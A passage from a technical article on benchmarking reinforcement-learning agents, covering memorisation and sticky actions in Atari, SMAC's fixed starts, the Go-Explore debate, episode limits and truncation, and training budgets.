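3. It adds the new path to the tree, along with the points each action earned.
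4. It works back from the end of the path to the root, updating the values on the way. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so the agent takes them only by chance.

The value of taking action *a* after history *h* is

*q*(*h*, *a*) = *r* + max *q*(*h*′, *b*),

where *r* is the number of points the action earned, *h*′ is the history it led to, and the maximum runs over the actions *b* available there. Suppose the best game so far scored 200 points, 120 of them after the 300th decision. In a later game, a random action at that decision leads to 150 more points. The backward pass replaces 120 with 150 and raises every value above it in the tree by 30, so the next game follows the new path and scores 230.

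The Brute needs to try each action only once, because the game will respond the same way next time. It also acts randomly less often at nodes it has visited more, so it mostly repeats its opening and experiments later in the game. Anyone rebuilding it will have to choose between two formulas for the probability of a random action. One appendix of the paper gives 0.05/log(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of visits to the node, and another gives 0.005/log(*n* + 2), roughly a tenth as much.

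### Five games with and without randomness

Machado and colleagues ran the Brute, DQN and Blob-PROST on the five games that ALE's creators had set aside for tuning. Blob-PROST uses hand-designed features and needs less computation than DQN. Each agent played 50 million frames, and its score was its average over the last 100 training episodes. They ran DQN five times and the other two agents 24 times each, then repeated everything with sticky actions.

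| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Blob-PROST | Blob-PROST, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

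Without randomness, the Brute came first in both Asterix and Space Invaders, scoring almost twice as much as DQN in Asterix and more than twice as much in Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it came last in both games, and its score fell by 96% in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders. Bellemare and colleagues had reported in 2015, under a different protocol, that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

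The Brute fails in Freeway even when the game is deterministic. The player guides a chicken across a road and scores only on reaching the far side. The Brute moves at random once it is past the part of the game it has memorised, and random steps up and down rarely get the chicken across. A low score from a memorising agent therefore does not prove that a game requires reactions, because the agent may never have found a good sequence to memorise.

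Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially hurt only the Brute. This holds for DQN, whose scores fell by at most 11% and rose slightly in two games. It holds less well for Blob-PROST, which lost 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders, more than the variation between its 24 runs can easily explain. Sticky actions can therefore change the gap between two learners by several percentage points, even when neither memorises the game, so both need the same sticky-action setting.

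### The arithmetic of sticky actions

With sticky actions, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 at each frame, so a change of action can arrive late. Suppose an agent in Breakout is moving the paddle left and switches to right. The paddle keeps moving left for *k* more frames if the emulator repeats the old action *k* times in a row and then accepts the new one. The probability of this is

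0.25ᵏ × 0.75.

| Extra frames of the old action | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 18.75% |
| 2 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 or more | 0.4% |

The same rule gives the average delay *m*. A quarter of the time, the switch is delayed by one frame and then has the same chance of being delayed again, so *m* = 0.25 × (1 + *m*). This gives *m* = 1/3 of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds.

The 2017 preprint by Machado and colleagues puts the exponent on the wrong factor, giving (1 − ς)ᵏς, where ς is the probability of repeating the previous action. By the definition of sticky actions, the formula should be (1 − ς)ςᵏ. With ς = 0.25, the preprint's version would mean that a new action takes effect at once only a quarter of the time and arrives three frames late on average. Its probabilities also add up to 1, so checking the sum does not reveal the error.

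Sticky actions affect an agent only when it switches actions, because once the emulator has accepted the new action, repeating the previous one changes nothing. They have no effect on a policy that holds one button down throughout the game. With a frame skip of four, the chance that a new action fails to run at all before the agent's next decision is 0.25⁴, or 1 in 256. Applying the rule once per decision, outside the frame skip, would delay a quarter of all changes by four or more frames and raise the average delay from 0.33 frames to 1.33.

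These small delays ruin a recording because they accumulate. The chance that 20 successive changes of action all take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, and a five-minute game can contain hundreds of changes. A delay that alters the picture puts the Brute in a history for which it has no stored values.

Sticky actions also differ from a random delay, because the agent can withdraw an action before it takes effect. In Q*bert, for example, the player loses a life by making a wrong hop at the edge of the pyramid. Under sticky actions, an agent about to land on the edge can switch to doing nothing, and the emulator will probably stop repeating the hop in time. Under a fixed random delay, the hop would continue until the delay ran out, whatever the agent did.

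The preprint does not explain why the probability is 0.25. According to Farama Foundation's documentation, it was the highest value at which human play-testers could not detect any lag. This is plausible, since few people would feel a delay of 6 milliseconds, and it makes 0.25 a sensible ceiling if the aim is to keep the games as hard as they were. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) makes the related point that a person can't reliably press a button on one particular frame. But the play-testing did not measure how much randomness it takes to defeat memorising agents, and Machado and colleagues' experiments compare only 0 and 0.25.

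### What the alternatives let through

In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone had already compared random repeats of the last action with two other disturbances, random actions during play and a random number of do-nothing actions (up to 499) at the start. They tested two agents on 61 games, both developed by evolving neural networks. One was a memoriser trained only on deterministic games, and the other had trained with occasional random actions. The long random openings hurt both agents. Random actions ruined the memoriser's play even at a rate of 1 in 200. Repeats hurt the memoriser just as badly but had very little effect on the other agent, as a test for memorisation should.

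Machado and colleagues reviewed a wider set of methods. The main ones compare as follows:

| Method | What it leaves open to a memoriser | What it costs other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random idle start | Everything after the opening | Nothing, but it has no effect in some games, such as Freeway |
| Human starts | Everything after the opening | Some scores become unreachable |
| Random action noise | Little | A single random move can be fatal |
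| Random frame skip | Perfectly timed first frames for every action | No reactions during a skip |
| Sticky actions | Little | An average delay of a third of a frame per change |

An idle start of up to 30 turns creates at most 31 different openings, and the game is deterministic after each one, so an agent like the Brute can store a separate sequence for every opening. Machado and colleagues say that such agents still perform well under this method, though they give no scores. Hausknecht and Stone's memoriser's score changed in every game but Pitfall when the opening varied, but it had learned only one opening before facing others, whereas the Brute can learn under the varied openings.

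Human starts have the same weakness, though with a longer list of openings, and someone has to choose the positions. They also change what a score means, because an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong cannot reach the usual maximum of 21.

Random action noise breaks up memorised sequences, but it replaces the agent's choice with one that may have nothing to do with the game. In Q*bert, the replacement can send the character off the pyramid. Hausknecht and Stone also point out that if ALE overrides an action, it must either report the substitution, which complicates the software, or hide it, which leaves the agent learning from actions it did not take.

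Random frame skips, which OpenAI's Gym used, are the method most similar to sticky actions. However, the agent's action always starts on the frame it chose, so its reaction time remains perfect and only the end of the action is uncertain. Random frame skips also rule out agents that act on every frame, and they make the discount random because each decision covers a varying amount of game time.

Both start methods also allow exploits that depend on exact timing, because the agent keeps full control after it takes over. Machado and colleagues mention a bug in Q*bert that an agent can trigger with a perfectly timed sequence of actions.

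### Winning StarCraft battles without looking

SMAC has no equivalent of sticky actions, and each of its battles always starts the same way. Ellis and colleagues tested whether teams could win these battles from memory. They trained MAPPO and QMIX twice, once with the usual observations and once with policies that received only the number of steps since the battle began and which agent they were controlling. Both versions could still use the state of the whole map in training, as the rules allow.

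Across the benchmark, the blind teams did worse than the sighted ones, but the gap varied enormously:

- In four scenarios, among them 2s3z and 3s5z, MAPPO's blind teams did as well as its sighted ones.
- In 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, where Marines face a larger force of Marines, blind teams still won often, though well below the sighted rate.
- In 2c_vs_64zg, MAPPO's blind team learned nothing, while QMIX's did well.
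- In only four maps did neither method find a good blind policy: corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

A high win rate on 2s3z is weak evidence that a team responds to what its enemies do, but one on corridor is much better evidence.

The blind teams probably had a hint about which enemies were in range, since Ellis and colleagues say they removed SMAC's mask of valid actions only in their harder variant of SMACv2. Some of the wins may be partly due to that hint, and not only to the fixed starts.

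In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues trained another network to reproduce QMIX's estimate of how much reward the team will collect, with various information hidden from it. Given only the time step, the network had a typical error of 5% to 10% of the average estimate for most of a battle, with a peak of about 15%. The time step alone therefore nearly determined QMIX's estimate. This is weaker evidence than the blind victories, because two actions may differ in value by less than 5%, and a network with a small error could still rank them wrongly.

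Ellis and colleagues responded with SMACv2, which randomises armies and starting positions. It draws every unit from three types belonging to one of the game's three races, using the same fixed probabilities in training and testing. In some battles, the allies start at random places on one side and the enemies start in mirrored positions. In others, the allies start in the middle with enemies along the four diagonals. The standard set has five army sizes for each race, from 5 against 5 to 20 against 23.

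When Ellis and colleagues ran a blind version of MAPPO on these battles, it failed to learn a good policy on any of them, including those that teams that could see often won. They also repeated the hidden-facts experiment. Hiding everything raised the error by at most 7% of the average estimate on SMAC and by at least 12% on SMACv2.

SMACv2 randomises only the start of each episode, an approach Machado and colleagues thought too weak for Atari. It works in SMACv2 because there are many more possible starts. Thirty idle turns give an Atari agent a few dozen openings to memorise, but five units of three types can form 243 line-ups before counting their positions, and no agent can store a separate plan for each combination of line-up and positions.

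### Must training be random too?

In November 2018, a result from Uber AI Labs led researchers to ask when randomness has to apply. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reported average scores above 400,000 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best previous average was 11,347. The game gives points so rarely that random play almost never finds any, and in Machado and colleagues' tests DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames.

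In the first of its two phases, Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached, treating screens that look alike when shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels as the same place. It picks a place from the archive, returns there by loading a saved emulator state, takes random actions and adds any new places it finds. Loading saved states let it solve the first level 45 times faster than replaying the actions would have. In the second phase, a neural network learns to imitate the best routes from the first. The team trained and tested this network with random idle starts. A stronger version used facts about the game, such as the character's position and the number of keys it held, to decide which places counted as different.

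Critics' first objection was that Go-Explore had been tested without sticky actions, which the agent with the previous record had faced. Irpan (2018), in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, considered this a real fault but one easily fixed by repeating the second phase with sticky actions. The Uber team said it had not known about the shift away from idle starts. It first tested its existing networks with sticky actions, then retrained them.

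| Average score | Idle starts | Sticky actions, same networks | Sticky actions, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, screen only | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, with game facts | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall, with game facts | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

Changing the test alone lowered scores by 45% to 85%, so the objection was substantial. Retraining recovered most of the loss in two of the three cases, and every figure in the table is above the previous record.

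Irpan objected mainly that the first phase still depended on a deterministic game or on loading saved states. Irpan argued that researchers deliberately give Atari agents little information so that the same methods will work on unfamiliar problems, many of which offer no way to rewind. A solution found without randomness may also be the wrong one to make robust. Irpan's example is an archer with two targets, one with a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and one with a wide bullseye worth 50. In still air the archer should aim at the tiny one. If the archer hits it 10% of the time in gusty wind and the wide one 90% of the time, the tiny target averages 10 points a shot and the wide one 45. A learner that starts from the still-air solution would then be practising the wrong shot.

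Lehman and colleagues replied that testing must include randomness, but whether training should depends on the purpose. They argued that most applications of reinforcement learning will train in simulators, because learning agents need huge amounts of practice and can do damage in the real world. In their view, if a simulator can run without randomness and the finished robot works reliably, it does not matter how the robot learned. They accepted that an agent learning directly in the real world cannot turn randomness off. They proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases, and conceded that an earlier method, Random Network Distillation, still held the record on the version with random training.

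By the previous section's rule, the ability to load a saved state is part of the test, because no player can do that with a joystick. Go-Explore's finished networks can fairly be compared with other finished networks under sticky actions. During training, however, Go-Explore had a different and easier problem than Random Network Distillation, so the scores do not show which would learn better under the same conditions.

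Later experiments give each side some support. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) adopted sticky actions as the standard for testing and excluded other researchers' results that had been obtained only with idle starts. They ran the two-phase method on 11 hard games. Under sticky actions, the networks scored higher than the deterministic routes they had learned from in seven games and lower in three. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that a lucky route may be impossible to repeat reliably in a random game, as in the archery example, but report that this was not a major obstacle in their experiments.

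There is also evidence that randomness in training changes which methods work. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) compared BYOL-Explore with a modified version of it on Montezuma's Revenge, using three seeds. Both agents explore by seeking out what they cannot yet predict. They did equally well without sticky actions. With sticky actions and curiosity as the only reward, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost at once, while the modified version still explored most of the rooms. Training without randomness would have hidden this difference, even though neither agent relied on memorising the game.

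Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version of Go-Explore that does not load saved states. It trains a network to travel back to places in the archive, and they say it can cope with randomness throughout training. Given facts about the game, it averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, against 1,731,645 and 102,571 for the version that loads saved states. The gap does not isolate the effect of loading saved states, because the two versions also explore and learn differently, and the network version's scores were still rising when training stopped.

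## Setting the episode limit

An episode limit hardly affects the scores of weak agents, which die long before they reach it, but it can change a strong agent's score severalfold.

### Games that never end

Researchers need a limit because some episodes would otherwise never end. In Atlantis, where the player defends a sunken city from passing ships, good agents never lose. An episode can also go on forever if the agent never presses the button that starts one of the frozen games on the Farama Foundation's list.

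The emulator can also freeze mid-game. When Toromanoff and colleagues trained agents without a limit, Battle Zone consistently reached a state in which more than 20 hours of random actions neither scored nor ended the game. Yar's Revenge did the same, though less often. They found these faults by chance and think other games probably have them too. A single frozen episode can spoil a training run, because the agent keeps collecting useless experience until someone stops the run.

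Some agents survive without earning points. *ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a new learning algorithm with four older ones on 40 Atari games. In Elevator Action and Tutankham, policies trained with TRPO, one of the older algorithms, could reach a point where their episodes never ended. The program recorded a score only at game over, so these runs had no score. Zhang and colleagues retrained TRPO with a limit of 30,000 decisions per episode. The limit cut short only Elevator Action episodes, and these often had scores near zero.

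A program that records only finished games can also bias an average without producing any obvious gap. Suppose an agent plays ten games. It loses eight early with 1,000 points each and is still playing the other two, with 50,000 points each, when training stops. The program reports an average of 1,000, while the average over all ten games is 10,800. A limit would have ended the two long games, and the average would have included them.

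### Frames, decisions and minutes

On Atari, a limit of 18,000 frames is 5 minutes of play, and 108,000 frames is 30 minutes. Many papers instead give the limit in agent steps, so the equivalent playing time depends on the frame skip.

| Limit in decisions | Playing time at frame skip 4 | Playing time at frame skip 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 27,000 | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
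| 30,000 | 33 minutes 20 seconds | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 108,000 | 2 hours | 8 hours |

The last row shows the result of entering ALE's usual 108,000 in a wrapper that counts decisions. ALE itself counts frames, so its own limit stays at half an hour whatever the frame skip. If both limits are on, the shorter one ends the episode. At a frame skip of 16, ALE's limit is shorter than a wrapper limit of 27,000 decisions, so the wrapper limit has no effect unless ALE's is switched off.

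Zhang and colleagues used two of the limits in the table. They stopped TRPO episodes after 30,000 decisions, and they stopped every Atlantis episode after 27,000 to guarantee that it ended. At their frame skip of four, these limits are 33 and 30 minutes. Their scoring rule averages over the last 2% of 6 million training decisions, and only about four full-length Atlantis episodes fit into those 120,000 decisions.

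A mistake in the episode limit sometimes shows up as an impossible score. The 2017 paper that introduced PPO lists 2,311,815 points in Atlantis. Toromanoff and colleagues consider this almost certainly wrong, because no agent seems able to score so much in 30 minutes. Their Rainbow agent reached 858,765 in that time, or about 28,600 points a minute. At that rate, it would have needed about 80 minutes to match the PPO figure. They add that the paper on C51, one of the methods that Rainbow combines, contained the same mistake until a correction was published.

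### How much the limit changes a score

Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow and their variant, Rainbow-IQN, for 200 million frames per game and recorded both agents' scores at three episode limits. The percentages are again relative to human world records.

| Limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
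| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| No limit | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Rainbow-IQN leads at every episode limit. But Rainbow's median score with a 30-minute limit equals Rainbow-IQN's with a 5-minute limit, so a table that compared those two scores would show a tie.

The limit affects some games more than others. In 35 of the 61 games, Rainbow's score is the same at all three limits because its games end within five minutes. Moving from 5 minutes to 30 changes the score by more than a tenth in 13 games. Removing the 30-minute limit changes it in only four: Atlantis, Defender, Enduro and Video Pinball. The next table shows three of these games, along with Asteroids and Breakout. "Endless" means that the agent was still playing and scoring after 100 hours.

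| Game | Agent | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Rainbow | 129,392 | 858,765 | Endless |
| | Rainbow-IQN | 130,475 | 839,433 | Endless |
| Defender | Rainbow | 18,525 | 30,976 | Endless |
| | Rainbow-IQN | 19,004 | 24,926 | Endless |
| Enduro | Rainbow | 370 | 2,333 | 6,044 |
| | Rainbow-IQN | 373 | 2,317 | 5,147 |
| Asteroids | Rainbow | 1,717 | 1,717 | 1,717 |
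| | Rainbow-IQN | 30,839 | 159,426 | Endless |
| Breakout | Rainbow | 173 | 173 | 173 |
| | Rainbow-IQN | 175 | 175 | 175 |

In Atlantis and Enduro, the agent scores at a steady rate until the episode ends, so six times the playing time yields a little over six times the score. Strong agents therefore finish with nearly equal scores. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that the published scores of Rainbow and two other strong agents in Atlantis and Video Pinball are nearly identical for this reason, and that the small differences do not reflect the algorithms. Their own Atlantis results support this. Rainbow-IQN leads by 1% with a 5-minute limit and Rainbow leads by 2% with a 30-minute limit, but neither lead means much with only one training run per agent.

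A short limit can also understate a real difference between agents. In Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN's score is 18 times Rainbow's with a 5-minute limit and 93 times with a 30-minute limit. Without a limit, Rainbow-IQN played endlessly in all five runs, while Rainbow never did.

Without a limit, an endless game has no finite score to average, so Toromanoff and colleagues count each one as 200% of the world record. Based on their per-game scores, Rainbow's mean rises by 7.45 percentage points when the 30-minute limit is removed, and 6.75 of those points come from counting Atlantis and Defender as 200%. If endless games counted as 100%, Rainbow's mean without the limit would be 21.1% instead of 24.5%. The median rises only because Defender moves from the bottom half of the games to the top half.

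The 200% score for Defender is probably too high. Between the fifth and thirtieth minutes, Rainbow gained about 500 points a minute. At that pace it would have about 3 million points after 100 hours, half the world record of 6 million. In Atlantis, by contrast, it would pass the record after about six hours.

### SABER's rule and the case for a cap

Toromanoff and colleagues think a limit should not penalize an agent for playing well. They add that human players needed several hours to set the world records, so a half-hour limit makes comparison with those records unfair. SABER therefore sets the limit at 100 hours and ends an episode early after five minutes without reward.

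This rule works well for most of the broken games. It ends a frozen Battle Zone episode, or a game of Breakout in which the agent never serves, after five minutes instead of 30. It would also have stopped the TRPO agents that survived in Elevator Action without scoring, and given them an appropriate near-zero score.

The rule could end episodes too early in games where points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might spend six minutes crossing rooms to reach the next key, and the rule would end the episode before it got there. Toromanoff and colleagues do not report how often the rule cut off an agent that was making progress. Rainbow scored zero in that game, so their experiments could hardly have shown the problem.

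The rule also has no effect on an agent that keeps collecting small rewards. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to take the same one repeatedly until time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The loops did not always raise the score, since both agents' results in Bank Heist are the same at all three limits. But Rainbow's score in Elevator Action rose from 13,421 at 5 minutes to 85,499 at 30, and because the game has a known loop, this increase is weak evidence of skill.

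The main argument for a fixed cap is that it limits the frames each episode uses. An episode of 100 hours takes 21.6 million frames, so a training run of 200 million frames fits only nine. SABER recommends reporting the average of 100 consecutive training episodes, which no agent can complete in an endless game. With a 30-minute cap, 100 episodes take at most 10.8 million frames. A cap also makes training more varied, because the agent sees the opening of the game more often and does not spend days in one session.

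Rainbow scores the same with the 30-minute cap as with no limit in 57 of the 61 games, and the cap is also ALE's default. It is therefore a reasonable choice for comparing agents about as strong as Rainbow. But Toromanoff and colleagues argue that more successful agents reach the cap in more games, and that those games then no longer help to tell the agents apart.

### Termination and truncation in learning

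A limit also affects what an agent learns, depending on how its learning algorithm treats the final step. Many agents keep an estimate *V*(*s*) of the discounted reward still to come from a state *s*. After each decision, the agent receives a reward *r*, arrives in a new state *s*′, and moves its estimate for the old state toward a target. The target for an ordinary step is

*r* + γ*V*(*s*′),

where γ is the discount. If the game is over, there is nothing more to come, so the target is just *r*. This is termination.

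Truncation differs from termination because the game could have continued. If the limit exists only for the researcher's convenience, the agent could still have earned rewards after the last step, so the right target is *r* + γ*V*(*s*′), as for any other step. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping, where "bootstrapping" means building one estimate on another. If the limit is part of the task, the right target is *r*, but the value of a state then depends on how much time remains, so the agent needs the remaining time as an input.

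Confusing the two cases gives the agent contradictory lessons. Take an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every decision in a game that never ends, with a discount of 0.99. The true value of every state is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Now suppose that the researcher stops each episode after *T* decisions and the learning algorithm treats the stop as a game over. The agent has no clock, so all its states look alike. One update in *T* has a target of 1, and the others have a target of 1 + γ*V*. The estimate settles where

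*V* = 1 + γ(1 − 1/*T*)*V*, which gives *V* = 1/(1 − γ + γ/*T*).

| Decisions per episode | Estimated value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 66.9 | −33% |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | −9% |
| 4,500 (Atari, 5 minutes at skip 4) | 97.8 | −2% |
| 27,000 (Atari, 30 minutes at skip 4) | 99.6 | −0.4% |

The average error is small on Atari but can be larger for simulated robots, which commonly have episodes of 1,000 decisions. The error is also uneven across states. A state that the agent reaches only at the end of a good run always gets a target of 1, so the learning algorithm undervalues states that only good play can reach.

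Pardo and colleagues found this pattern when they trained PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, with 10 seeds each. In tasks such as Walker2d and Humanoid, where a robot learns to walk, ordinary PPO at first performed about as well as a version that received the remaining time as an input. It then levelled off, because better agents reached the time limit more often and trained on more of the contradictory targets. With a discount of 1, ordinary PPO often diverged.

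*Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested the other remedy, continuing to use *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) at the limit, and reported significant improvements. The improvements were largest for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more easily than the others. The paper also notes that researchers often overlook this choice or don't document it.

The opposite mistake is to treat a real game over as a truncation. Suppose a Breakout agent expects 10 more points when it drops its last ball. The correct target is *r*, which is 0. If the program uses *r* + γ*V*(*s*′), the target stays near 10, and the agent never learns that it can't score after losing its last ball.

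A small grid experiment by Pardo and colleagues shows how far the choice can change behaviour. The agent could walk to a goal worth 50 or to one worth 20, each move cost 1, and every episode stopped after three steps. They trained three agents:

- the agent that treated the stop as an ordinary game over always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to arrive;
- the agent that knew the remaining time headed for the nearest goal only if it could reach it, and otherwise stayed put;
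- the agent that used partial-episode bootstrapping headed for the more rewarding goal, as if it had unlimited time.

The last two agents each behaved correctly for a different task, and the same thing happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An agent that knew the remaining time learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the episode ended, which gained a little distance but would have been a serious failure if the test had continued. An agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Training episodes can therefore be shorter than test episodes if the algorithm handles the time limit properly.

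ALE has made this easier by reporting termination and truncation separately since version 0.8.0, released in September 2022, according to the Farama Foundation's release notes. The notes also describe two settings that label a lost life differently. Version 0.8.0 added a setting that truncates the episode when a life is lost, while version 0.11.1 changed ALE's tool for running many games at once so that it terminates the episode when its life setting is on. An algorithm that follows these labels uses *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) as its target in the first case and *r* in the second. The agent learns that losing a life is bad only in the second case, and this is usually why the setting is used.

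Agents in a comparison should share the same episode limit, because it is part of the test, but they may use different learning targets at the limit, since the target is part of the algorithm. A researcher who corrects an error in this target for a new method but not for the baseline will credit the method with the gain from the correction. When the limit is fixed, an agent may also observe the elapsed time, because an agent with memory could count the steps.

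### When the limit is part of the task

Some tasks need a deadline. Pardo and colleagues built one in which a car is stuck behind a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Waiting moves the car up one place half the time. Overtaking works 80% of the time but has a 10% risk of a crash, which ends the episode. The driver earns a reward only by reaching the exit, so it should wait when there is plenty of time and overtake when the deadline is near. The agent that was given the remaining time learned to switch between the two.

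SMAC's battles are of this kind because a team that runs out of time loses. Without this rule, a team could avoid defeat by retreating forever, and the battle would have no result. A learning algorithm that treats the timeout as a truncation would make the same mistake as the Breakout agent above, since it would still estimate future rewards for a battle already lost.

Changing the episode limit can reverse a ranking in SMAC, as with the two Breakout agents compared earlier. For example, one team might win 70% of its battles, all within 100 steps, while a slower team wins 50% within 100 steps and another 40% in the next 100. The first team leads 70% to 50% under a 100-step limit but trails 70% to 90% under a 200-step limit.

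AtariBench limits each run to 30 seconds, although the games normally have no deadline. The game pauses while the model thinks, and if the model loses all its lives early, a new game starts and the points continue to accumulate. Fu and colleagues adopted this rule because they found that scores at game over depended on the wording of the instructions. In Phoenix, a shooting game, they added a warning that being hit costs lives and that avoiding hits was the top priority. They also sorted 100 samples of each model's written reasoning by whether the model was aiming for points or survival.

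| Model | Average score, normal prompt | Average score, survival prompt | Survival-focused samples, normal prompt | Survival-focused samples, survival prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 177.9 | 195.4 | 19 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 239.5 | 243.8 | 34 | 16 |

This is weak evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 17.5 points, but its scores in a separate set of 30 Phoenix runs had a standard deviation of 107, so a 30-run average has a standard error of about 20. After the warning, fewer samples of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning focused on survival, the opposite of the expected effect.

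Fu and colleagues have a better argument in the smaller spread of scores. In Demon Attack, the standard deviation fell from 52% of the average at game over to 33% in the 30-second window, and in Phoenix it fell from 62% to 44%. But the window measures something different. A model that dies after 20 seconds loses only the time it takes to restart, so reckless play lowers its score much less than it would under normal rules.

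The length of a "30-second" run depends on the assumed frame rate. Fu and colleagues take ALE to run at 30 frames a second and repeat each action for three frames, which gives 10 actions a second. On that description, a run has 300 actions and 900 frames, which would last only 15 seconds on the original console at 60 frames a second. This doesn't affect the comparison between models, because all of them had the same limit, but a human player given 30 seconds on the original console would get twice as much play.

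One study set up its baseline well by running agents trained for a single game in the same 30-second window as the models it tested. It downloaded trained agents for 16 of its 20 games, because published scores from half-hour episodes would not have been comparable. The specialised agents came first in 14 of the 16 games.

### Choosing, applying and reporting a limit

A comparison that depends on published scores should use the episode limit under which those scores were measured. A single training run can give results for more than one limit if the score is recorded at frame 18,000 and the same episode continues to frame 108,000, as Toromanoff and colleagues did. This works because an agent that doesn't observe elapsed time plays the first five minutes the same way whatever the limit.

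When both methods are run from scratch, 30 minutes is a sensible default for Atari. Researchers should also count how many test episodes reach the limit. If none do, the limit had no effect on the scores. If nearly all do for both agents, the scores measure only how fast each agent collects points, and a longer test on those few games would be more informative than more precise scores. SMAC experiments should keep the maintainers' limits.

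The episode limit should be set in frames, inside the game software, and the average score should include truncated episodes. Breakout offers an easy way to check the limit. If no wrapper serves the ball and the agent does nothing, the game can't end by itself, so the number of decisions before the episode stops is the actual limit. With ALE's default and a frame skip of four, it should be 27,000, and the software should label the stop as a truncation.

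A paper can report its episode limit, the learning target it used there, and how many test episodes reached it in about two sentences: "We limited training and test episodes to 108,000 frames (27,000 decisions). We used *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) as the learning target at the limit, which all Atlantis test episodes and no Breakout test episodes reached."

Many papers don't state the episode limit, but readers can often infer it from the Atlantis score. Both of Toromanoff and colleagues' agents scored about 130,000 with a 5-minute limit and about 850,000 with a 30-minute limit. A well-trained agent that scored close to 130,000 almost certainly played for 5 minutes, and one that scored close to 850,000 almost certainly played for 30. A score in the millions means a longer limit or a mistake. Enduro can serve as a second check, with scores of about 370 at 5 minutes and 2,300 at 30.

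## Counting training and choosing the score to report

A training run produces thousands of episode scores, but a results table reports one number per game, and often only one per method. Researchers have to decide how much training each agent gets, which of its scores count, and how to average them over runs and games. Any of these decisions can change which agent ranks highest, even if all the agents played the same games under the same episode limit.

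### Episodes, agent steps and frames

When training is limited to a fixed number of episodes, as in the original ALE experiments, an agent that finds a good policy early survives longer and so gets more training data than a slower learner. Machado and colleagues point out that this can magnify differences between agents.

A budget counted in agent steps gives every agent the same number of decisions, but the amount of game played depends on the frame skip. Counting frames keeps the amount of play equal, and the Procgen contest organisers did this by counting steps of the underlying game. SMAC counts agent steps, but its rules fix the frame skip, so the amount of play is still equal.

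The table converts the Atari budgets that Castro lists, at 60 frames a second and a frame skip of four.

| Budget in frames | Agent steps | Playing time |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 ("Atari 100k") | 100,000 | 1.85 hours |
| 4 million | 1 million | 18.5 hours |
| 40 million | 10 million | 7.7 days |
| 100 million | 25 million | 19.3 days |
| 200 million ("Atari 200M") | 50 million | 38.6 days |

Of the two standard budgets, "Atari 200M" counts frames and "Atari 100k" counts agent steps, so the larger is 500 times the smaller, not 2,000 times. Castro's paper gives the playing time for 200 million frames as "around 38 hours", but it should be around 38 days. Thirty-eight hours of play is only 8.2 million frames.

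Atari 100k covers 26 games and tests how much an agent can learn from little experience. *Learning Transformer-Based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) describes the benchmark's training budget as similar to the time a person would need to become reasonably good.

Researchers also have to decide whether to finish an episode if the training budget runs out partway through it. The DQN team stopped immediately, while Liang and colleagues let the last episode finish. Machado and colleagues consider the extra frames negligible, which is true at 200 million frames, where a half-hour episode adds at most 0.05%. On Atari 100k the same episode could add 27%, so the agents being compared on that benchmark need the same rule.

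### Rankings that change with the budget

Longer training raises scores much more in some games than in others. When Machado and colleagues trained Blob-PROST, its Freeway score was 28.7 after 10 million frames and 31.8 after both 50 million and 200 million. Its Asterix score at the same three points was 2,088, 3,411 and 4,395. A comparison at 10 million frames would therefore measure the agent close to its 200-million-frame score in Freeway, but at less than half of it in Asterix.

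The order of two methods can also reverse as training continues. On a benchmark where agents defend a simulated computer network, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) compares two versions of a defender called KEEP, one trained with a particular check and one without it. After 100 weight updates, the version without the check was ahead. From 200 updates through 400, it was behind in every seed. A researcher who stopped at 100 updates would have concluded that the check hurts performance. The comparison covers only early learning, so it does not show which version would be ahead at the end of a full run.

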